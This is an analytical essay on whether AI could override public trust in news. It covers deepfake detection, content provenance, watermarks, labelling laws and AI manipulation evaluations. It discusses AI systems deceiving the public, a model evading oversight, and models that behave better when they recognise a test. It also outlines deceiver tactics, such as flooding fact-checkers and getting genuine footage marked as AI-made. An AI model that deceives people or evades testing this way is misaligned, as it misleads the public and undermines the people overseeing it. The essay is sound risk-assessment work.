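Software can catch flaws that people miss, and the Brennan Center's essay reports accuracies well above 90% on collections of known deepfakes. Accuracy is likely to be lower in practice, according to the essay, because a detector trained on existing methods does less well against a new one, and a forger can add invisible edits designed to fool it. In 2025, Geissler and colleagues still described automated tools as often inaccurate and quick to become obsolete.

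Even an accurate detector can mislead a newsroom that treats its results as proof. Suppose it flags 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips, so a fake is 19 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine clip. If a newspaper's own correspondents send it 10,000 clips and 100 are fake, the detector flags 95 of the fakes and 495 of the genuine ones, so about five flags in six are false alarms. If the detector catches only half of the fakes from a new generator, a clean result on a suspicious clip is weak evidence that the clip is genuine, because genuine clips pass only 1.9 times as often as those fakes (0.95 ÷ 0.5).

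A detector's result is therefore best treated as one more source, partly independent of the others because whether software flags a clip has little to do with whether the airport confirms the story. But a deceiver who can use the same detector can keep making versions of a fake until one passes, so a clean result is then almost no evidence that the clip is real.

### Signed files

Instead of looking for signs that a recording is fake, a camera can supply evidence that it is real. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that states where the file came from and how people edited it. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. In outline, it works like this:

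1. The camera calculates a short code from the contents of the file. Changing even one pixel would change the code.
2. It signs the code with a secret key, along with details such as the time and the device.
3. If someone crops or brightens the picture, compatible software records the edit and signs the new version.
4. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the file is the one that was signed.

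If a forger has only a 1% chance of getting hold of a valid key, a signed clip of the explosion is again 100 times as likely to appear if the explosion happened as if it didn't, however good fake videos become. Newspapers and camera makers have reason to want signed footage. According to the Brennan Center, the groups promoting the signing standard include Canon, Nikon, Adobe, the Associated Press and the BBC.

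The record is easy to lose, however. A screenshot doesn't preserve it, and some platforms strip it from files when people upload them. Whether there is a record at all also depends on who was filming. News organisations can sign their footage of planned events, but bystanders with ordinary phones often film the unexpected ones. A protester filming the police may also not want a file that shows where she was and when.

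A valid record also doesn't show whether the caption is true. A camera will sign footage of a staged scene just as it signs footage of a real one. A signed video of a burning apartment block in Kharkiv can show that the block burned, but not who fired the shell. A deceiver who misrepresents only the cause of an event doesn't have to break the signature.

### Watermarks and the tools that read them

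Developers can also mark what their AI makes. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes an image's pixels or a recording's frequencies in ways that people can't see or hear but software can detect. Because the mark is part of the picture, it can survive cropping, compression and screenshots, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report. But Senator Josh Becker, who wrote a California labelling bill, warns that compression, added noise or deliberate spoofing can still defeat some methods, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1000* (2026).

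Text watermarks are weaker. A language model often has several suitable words to choose from, and a watermark uses a secret key to make it favour some of them. Suppose ordinary text uses the favoured words in half of these choices and marked text uses them in 60%. In 400 choices, chance would produce about 200 favoured words, give or take 10, so finding 240 is strong evidence of a mark. In a post with 25 choices, the mark adds only two or three favoured words, which could easily be chance. According to Infostart, people can also remove the mark by rewriting the text or translating it into another language and back. So watermarks probably won't expose swarms of accounts that write short posts.

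Lead Stories' fact-check *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (October 2026) shows that verification tools can work, but that users need to know which one to check. The site's staff uploaded a still from the viral video to OpenAI Verify, a public tool, which found a SynthID mark that OpenAI's software had added. Hive, a commercial detector, rated a clip from the same video 92.7% likely to be AI-generated. Google's Gemini can also read SynthID marks, but only those from Google's own tools. Someone who had asked Gemini about the video would have found no mark and might have concluded that it was real.

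A missing mark doesn't prove a recording genuine, because a deceiver can use a model that adds none. Marks on other people's fakes may even make the deceiver's fake more believable. Suppose half of 100 dramatic clips are fake and viewers can't tell which, so each has a 50% chance of being real. If platforms label 45 of the fakes, 50 of the 55 unlabelled clips are real, and viewers may reasonably give each of them a 91% chance of being real, including the deceiver's fake. Becker's statement makes the same criticism of visible labels, which can imply that everything without one is authentic.

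This side effect mostly helps protect against an override, though. A deceiver attempting one wants people to reject genuine footage, and the labels have also raised the credibility of that footage from 50% to 91%. His best response would be to get genuine footage marked as AI. He could run it through an AI editing tool, post the altered copy, and claim that the mark proves the event never happened. Investigators would then have to find the original and show that it came first.

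### Labelling laws in December 2026

Both the European Union and California now require AI developers to mark what their systems make.

| Who has the duty | In force in early December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers, EU | Machine-readable marks on AI-made text, images, audio and video | Common technical standards for the marks |
| Professional users of AI, EU | Labels that people can see or hear on deepfakes; labels on some AI-written text about public affairs | |
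| AI developers, California | Hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, and a free tool to check them | |
| Large online platforms, California | | Ways for users to inspect provenance data, from 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of certain cameras and other recording devices, California | | Provenance data in new recordings, from 2028 |

The duties come from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, they have applied since 2 August 2026, but developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

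California's law took effect on 2 August for systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment signed on 30 September removed that threshold, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), so small developers now have the same duties. The table's later dates come from the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

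The EU rules have gaps that a propagandist could legally use. People who make a deepfake for personal, non-professional reasons don't have to label it, even if they post it on social media. AI-written text needs no visible label if a human editor has properly reviewed it and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it, so a propaganda site that met both conditions could leave its articles unlabelled. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, also mentions an exemption from marking for systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime.

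According to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission hasn't found any single marking method that meets the Act's requirements, so developers have to combine several.

More fundamentally, these laws only work on companies that obey them. A foreign intelligence service can run its own model that doesn't mark its output, and a misaligned AI hiding a cyberattack would be very unlikely to label its cover story as AI-generated. But the laws can reduce the number of unmarked fakes that ordinary users make, so investigators have fewer to examine and liars have fewer to cite when they claim that real evidence is fake.

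### How long checking takes

Even when experts can establish the truth, a false story may have hours or days to spread first. Experts told Gooch that AI-made content now fills the gap while news organisations are still trying to verify details. The bear cub video appeared on X on 30 September, and the Lead Stories fact-check came out on 6 October. A six-day delay matters little for a story about a bear. Fact-checkers presumably move faster when lives are at stake, but a town with three hours to evacuate would need an answer within that time.

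A deceiver could slow verification by giving checkers more to check. If a verification desk has eight people who each work eight hours a day, and each clip takes three hours to examine, the desk can check about 21 clips a day. If 500 fakes and 20 genuine clips arrive in one day and the staff choose at random, each genuine clip has about a 4% chance of being checked that day.

They can choose which clips to check, though, or start with other evidence. A reporter who drives to the dam and finds it broken has settled the main question, whatever the other 519 clips show. AI makes fakes easier to produce, but it doesn't make it harder to visit the dam. Large numbers of fakes are therefore a bigger problem where nobody can go and look, such as in a closed war zone or inside an AI company's servers.

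Crowd-written notes are meant to supply some of the missing verification. X shows a Community Note once enough people who usually disagree rate it helpful. This rule makes it hard for one side to control which notes appear, but agreement takes time and may never come on a divisive story. Notes can also be wrong, as when one called a genuine video of Netanyahu fake. AI accounts that had spent months posing as people on both sides could in principle supply the required agreement themselves.

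A fake video can't change once it is public, while detection methods improve, so the Brennan Center's essay predicts that certainty about a given recording will grow over time. This doesn't matter to a deceiver who needs only six hours, but one who needs people to reject a true report for years risks having any fabricated evidence exposed as detectors improve.

### Whether people accept the answer

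Experts explained the appearance of Netanyahu's hands within days, and several news organisations confirmed the Pretti footage, yet some people continued to reject both findings. Expert findings can still help, since corrections worked in experiments by Schiff and colleagues and by Costello and colleagues. But those participants were shown the correction, and most had no reason to think its source was part of a plot.

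A voter who believes that fact-checkers always defend the government learns nothing when they defend it again. According to the Brennan Center's essay, trust in American media outlets is already divided by party, so one side may discount the organisations best equipped to check a video.

The most convincing confirmation may come from someone who would rather the report were false. Pretti's family, for example, confirmed the video that his opponents were using against him. The family would have had a strong reason to say so if the video were fake, so their confirmation is stronger evidence than another from a supporter of the president. An attacker would also struggle to explain it as part of a plot, since the family and the president's supporters are very unlikely to be working together.

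Sources can also damage their own credibility. Gooch reports that the White House shared a photograph of an arrested activist, altered to make her look as if she was crying. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at Berkeley, thought AI had probably been used to make the change, and said such posts make it harder for the public to trust anything else the White House shares. When asked about the picture, officials pointed to a post that said the memes would continue. If the White House later had to confirm a real attack with a photograph, sceptics could cite the altered one as a reason to doubt it.

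Geissler and colleagues cite research suggesting that a picture or text can keep some of its persuasive effect after readers learn that it is AI-generated or manipulated. A viewer may accept that the video of the woman at the airport is fake and still come away thinking that such smuggling goes on. This effect makes false stories harder to fight in general, but it matters less for an override, because the deceiver then needs people to reject one particular true report.

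The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment suggests that a trusted newspaper may get an expert's finding to more people than the expert could, though mainly to people who already read it.

Courts have less difficulty with this because they don't depend on what people choose to read. The Brennan Center's essay describes lawyers who tried what it calls the "deepfake defense". One represented a man accused of taking a handgun to the US Capitol riot, and Tesla's lawyers argued that past remarks by Elon Musk about self-driving cars might be deepfakes. A judge can ask for the original file and make the person who recorded it testify, and jurors, unlike voters, have to hear the experts on both sides.

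## What a concrete pathway would need to show

The claim that AI could override a population's trust in news has several parts, and each needs support. A gap in one part can defeat the whole claim, however strong the evidence for the others. People who argue about it mostly discuss one part, the AI's persuasiveness.

Suppose someone makes the following claim. An AI company hides a failed safety test. A newspaper reports it, and two former engineers and leaked documents confirm the report. The company's chatbot then convinces the public that the story is false, so the government never orders the company to shut the model down. Eight questions can help us see how much of this claim the evidence supports.

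### The eight questions

1. Who acts, and why? The company has a motive and controls the chatbot. Records of it altering answers about itself in the past would support this step. The step looks weaker if many employees would have to cooperate and any of them could leak the order. If the supposed actor is the AI itself, the claim needs evidence that the model has such an aim and can distort its answers without its developers noticing.

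2. Which people must be affected, and how many? If the government acts only when voters demand it, the company has to fool a large share of voters. Polling and the history of similar decisions could show whether that is so. If a regulator can order the shutdown without public support, fooling the public achieves nothing.

3. Through what channel, and with what real reach? The useful figure is how many people ask the chatbot about the story and have no other source, which is much smaller than its number of users. Publishing a lot of material doesn't establish reach either. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", in which propagandists fill the web with false stories so that language models will learn them. They point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. To show that this works as a channel, someone would have to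 find chatbots repeating the stories to ordinary users.

4. What is the effect on belief in a well-attested event? The best evidence would be an experiment in which many people stop believing a report while several independent confirmations remain in front of them. If the effect shrank towards zero as the researchers added independent sources, that would count heavily against the claim.

5. Against what opposition? The newspaper will publish its documents, and rival chatbots will summarise them. An experiment in which nobody answers the AI is good evidence only about places where nobody can answer. The company might try to silence its critics instead. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI-run accounts could harass journalists and whistleblowers until they withdraw from public life. For this to help the company, the engineers would have to go quiet before many people had heard them.

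6. For how long? The public has to go on rejecting the report until the chance of a shutdown has passed. If the government will decide in three weeks and the chatbot's effect halves every week, only an eighth of it will be left. Follow-up surveys over the right period would show whether it lasts.

7. How do independent checks fail? A court could demand the test results, and another laboratory could repeat the test. The claim has to explain what stops each check, such as delay, distrust or the company's control over the evidence. One working check can be enough to defeat the plan.

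8. How does the belief lead to the harm? Somebody has to act differently because the public rejected the report. Past cases in which officials dropped an inquiry once voters stopped believing the allegations would support this step. It fails if the government would have left the model running anyway. Schroeder and colleagues suggest a different chain, in which growing doubts about election officials and courts make people willing to accept a postponed election. They present this as a conditional claim. Evidence that AI can create the doubts wouldn't show that people would then accept the postponement.

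### "A capable enough AI could"

This reply answers none of the eight questions. If "capable enough" means "able to do it", the sentence is true by definition. It becomes testable when someone specifies the ability and how much of it is needed. For example, they might predict that after a year of daily conversations, an AI could make 30% of its users reject a report that three independent sources had confirmed.

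Some obstacles can't be overcome with any amount of intelligence. If two people encrypt a message with a random key as long as the message and never reuse the key, no computer can recover the message without the key, because every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. We don't know whether a person's belief in a well-attested report is that secure, or whether a sufficiently skilled persuader could change it. There may be no sentence that would convince a resident who has just stood on a broken dam that it is intact, but there may well be one that would convince someone on another continent who has only read about it.

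### "Nobody has shown it"

The lack of a demonstration should reassure us only to the extent that existing experiments would have produced one if AI could cause an override. Suppose we start with a 10% credence that it could under certain conditions. If the experiments had only a 5% chance of revealing this ability if it exists, their failure to do so should lower our credence only to about 9.5%. If they had a 90% chance, our credence should fall to about 1%.

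Most existing experiments are closer to the first case. They test one conversation, usually about an opinion or an uncertain claim, and researchers can't ethically try to make a town ignore a real flood warning. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence against larger effects from a long relationship with an AI, or from a chatbot that everyone depends on. They are much stronger evidence against the claim that a single conversation with a current model can make most people reject a well-attested report, because their results point to much smaller effects.

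A sceptic who says an override is impossible is also making a claim, and should explain which step must fail and why. An easy precaution may be worth taking before anyone settles the argument, but that doesn't make an override more likely.

### Why multiplying eight guesses can mislead

Someone who gives each of the eight steps a 50% chance might multiply them and conclude that the whole pathway has a chance of 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. That is right only if success at one step tells us nothing about the others. The general formula is:

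P(all eight) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given 1) × P(step 3, given 1 and 2) × …

Later steps may be much more likely than they look in isolation, because one cause can help with several steps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a single actor controls most of what people see, and that each step has a 90% chance of succeeding with that control and a 40% chance without it. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But the chance that all eight succeed is 0.2 × 0.9⁸ + 0.8 × 0.4⁸, or about 8.7%, which is 22 times the 0.4% chance if the steps were independent. Nearly all of that 8.7% comes from the case in which one actor has control. Anyone who wants a better estimate should therefore study how likely that control is before refining the eight separate guesses.

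One step can also make another less likely to succeed. Telling more people the same lie, for example, gives more people a chance to expose it. If wide reach and secrecy each have a 50% chance, but only a 10% chance of occurring together, multiplying their separate chances gives 25%, which makes the plan look more likely to work than it is.

The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. A critic could split one 50% step into three parts, give each part 50%, and get 12.5%. If the whole step really has a 50% chance, three equally likely parts would each need a conditional chance of about 79%. A believer can make the opposite mistake by leaving out a step, which treats it as certain.

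Finally, there may be several routes to the same harm. If ten independent routes each have a 0.4% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is nearly 4%. But routes are rarely independent. If all ten fail whenever people can phone a witness, the chance that at least one works is only a little higher than the chance for a single route.

### Four scenarios

The table applies the eight questions to four scenarios that people often run together.

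| Question | Persuading a platform's users one by one | Brief confusion during a crisis | A dominant assistant or feed that distorts | A government that adds AI to censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A state, a party or an AI with many accounts | Anyone who gains from a short delay | The service's owner, or the AI itself | The government |
| Who must be affected? | Most users, if the aim needs broad belief | People in danger, or a few officials | People who would otherwise act on the report | Enough people to keep the rest from acting |
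| Real reach? | Weak: most people ignore strangers | Plausible while news is scarce | Potentially very high, but few people rely on one AI today | High: the state already controls major channels |
| Effect on belief? | Too small in one conversation; untested over years | Plausible, because doubt may be enough | Untested for well-attested events | Some documented cases, but nobody knows how many |
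| Opposition? | Strong | Weak in the first hours | Rival services and news outlets | Weak: the state can block or jail critics |
| Duration? | Most of the measured effect fades within a year | Only hours needed | Unknown | Sometimes years |
| Do checks fail? | Usually not | Some come too late | Only if rivals fail too or people stop looking | Often, inside the country |
| Does harm follow? | Only if the aim needs so many believers | Yes, if the delay is dangerous | Yes, if public belief would have changed the response | Yes, but AI's share of it is unclear |

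The usual objection targets the weakest scenario, in which an AI persuades all of a platform's users to stop believing the news. That scenario requires deceiving the most people and gives the deceiver the least control over what else they read.

Brief confusion is the most plausible scenario, but it usually falls short of overriding a population's trust in news and evidence, with evacuations the main exception. Three officials who hesitate for an hour because of a fake recording may cause a disaster while the rest of the country still trusts the news.

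A dominant assistant is the hardest scenario to judge because it requires a large group of people who get nearly all their news from one AI and seldom compare it with anything else, and no such group exists yet. The appearance of one would be evidence that the scenario was becoming more plausible, but earlier experiments on occasional chatbot users would be a poor guide to how the group would behave.

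The censorship scenario has the most evidence, but most of it is about control that governments had before AI. Suppose censorship already stops 90 people in every 100 from believing a report. An AI that persuades half of the other ten to disbelieve it adds only five people, though those five might include the ones who would have organised a protest. To show that AI made a difference, a researcher would have to compare places or periods with similar censorship but different use of AI.

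### Google DeepMind's threshold

AI developers that test for manipulation mainly study the fourth question, the effect on belief. Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it uses to assess severe risks from new models. In the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

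Before releasing a model that reached the threshold, Google DeepMind would need a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company recommends securing such a model at the least strict of the three levels it assigns to dangerous models, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and society to have defences. Those expectations are reasonable for gradual changes in public opinion, but not for a hoax during an evacuation.

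The threshold covers people who misuse a model. An AI that deceived the public for its own purposes would fall under a separate part of the framework, which concerns whether a model can evade oversight and undermine human control. Google DeepMind also considers background checks and access restrictions enough to guard against misuse by insiders. Those measures may stop a rogue employee, but they wouldn't stop a company whose owners ordered the manipulation.

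Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested Gemini 3 Pro on 610 people in Britain. Some talked to an AI that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read cards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not detectably more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the results were not close to its alert threshold, the level at which it would examine the risk more closely.

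The report's section on manipulation doesn't give a figure for that alert threshold, so an outsider can't tell how close the results came to it. A study of this size could also miss a modest improvement. Even with 421 people per model, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 percentage points or more if around half of the participants change their minds. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with limited external accountability.

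Google DeepMind has since published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, thezvi notes that the new model is much more likely to recognise when someone is testing it, and that the effect on test results is unclear. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, a low manipulation score is weaker evidence that it is safe.

### What the tests measure

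*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read one-sided cards, and rated their view again. Afterwards, the researchers offered them a chance to act on that view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

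In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative techniques when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the additional manipulation made no detectable difference to how many people changed their minds about policy. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

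One technique in the study, making people doubt their surroundings, comes close to what an override would require. People's beliefs tended to change more in conversations where the model used this technique, and less in those where it appealed to fear or guilt. These were exploratory correlations, so they don't show that the technique caused the change. The model may have used it more often with people who were already wavering.

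The results also varied by subject and country. The AI had the most success with investments and the least with supplements, and participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A reassuring result on British policy debates is therefore weak evidence about an election in India.

Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, which can be hard to interpret. An odds ratio of 2 could mean that the share of people who changed sides rose from 1% to 2%, or from 50% to 67%. The second change would matter far more for overriding a population's trust in news and evidence.

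The design doesn't address most of the other seven questions. In the policy studies, participants couldn't leave the browser window, because the researchers had invented the charities and didn't want anyone to look them up. This made sense for the experiment, but it removed the independent checks people would have in real life. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they studied individual text conversations and only partly addressed the manipulation of groups or societies. They also didn't test AI as a tool for producing propaganda.

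Google DeepMind's Helen King cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026) that the results don't necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The company plans to study audio, video and AI agents next, and is working out how to test deeply held beliefs ethically. None of this work would measure whether people keep a false belief through months of contrary news.

### OpenAI's decision and the European rules

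OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks for severe harm when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would address the risk by other means, including its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. The revised framework focuses on severe harms that are measurable and either immediate or irreversible.

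OpenAI and Google DeepMind both seem to regard manipulation as a slower danger than something like a biological weapon, but they drew different conclusions. OpenAI's approach makes sense if the main risk is a campaign that investigators can find and shut down. It gives less protection against a model that has become far more persuasive without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind's approach of testing before release could reveal such a model, provided the test resembles the situation in which the danger would arise. xAI also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks and weapons, in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

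The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four severe risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's definition of harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Covering both groups is useful for the second question, because a deceiver may need to mislead millions of voters or only one minister.

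The AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so they have to measure something milder, such as a small donation. Even a careful company can therefore assess the risk as required and still not know whether its model could make people reject a well-supported report.

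### Studies worth running

The cheapest useful study would be a survey that deceives nobody. After a major event, researchers could ask a new sample of 2,000 people whether it happened, first within hours and then again after a day, a week and a month. If 3% rejected a well-attested report, the survey would measure that share to within about 0.75 percentage points. Repeating this for many events would show how common such rejection is when nobody is making a special effort to cause it, and how quickly it fades. For example, a survey like this could have shown how many people thought Netanyahu's videos were fake.

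Researchers could also learn from chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot wrongly calls a genuine video fake, some users receive the wrong answer, while others avoid it because they ask before the error begins or after the company fixes it. With the users' consent, the company could let independent researchers survey both groups. The groups might differ in other ways, since people who ask first may follow the news more closely. But the study would measure how a real chatbot affects people who are free to check its answer elsewhere.

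Researchers could test whether repeated conversations build on one another by having an AI argue for something true. For example, some participants who underestimate a well-established risk could discuss it with an AI once a month for a year, while others discuss it only once. In some experiments, AI has been about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at rebutting them, so we could learn something about repeated deception from the results without misinforming anyone.

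The most direct test would be an online game set in an invented town. Participants would agree to play for several weeks, knowing that some sources in the game might mislead them. Each would have an AI assistant that at first gave accurate and useful answers. Then the town's dam would fail, and in some groups the assistant would deny it. Participants who stayed at home would lose part of their winnings, so the researchers could measure what people did as well as what they believed. By changing the number of independent sources reporting the failure, or letting participants consult a rival AI, the researchers could find out how much confirmation people need before they reject a trusted assistant's claim.

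Such a study would have to be fairly large. If participants never spoke to one another, researchers would need about 430 people in each condition to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who ignored the warning. But people in the same town would talk, so their decisions would be correlated. With 50 participants per town and a correlation of 0.05 between their decisions, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each condition would then need about 1,500 people across 30 towns.

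A game can't reproduce the fear of a real flood, and players who expect lies may be more suspicious than usual. It would still come closer to an override than a study that asks people about housing policy. The researchers should explain every falsehood afterwards and check that participants understand, as Akbulut and colleagues did with a video and a compulsory quiz. They should also publish what they measured, but not the messages that worked best.

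Newsrooms and emergency services could test the seventh question by holding drills. An organiser would send them both genuine and fabricated evidence about an invented event and record how long they took to reach the right answer. Separate volunteers, who knew it was an exercise, would then read the finding and say whether they believed it. If reaching the answer took five hours and an evacuation allowed only three, local officials would know they needed a faster way to confirm warnings.
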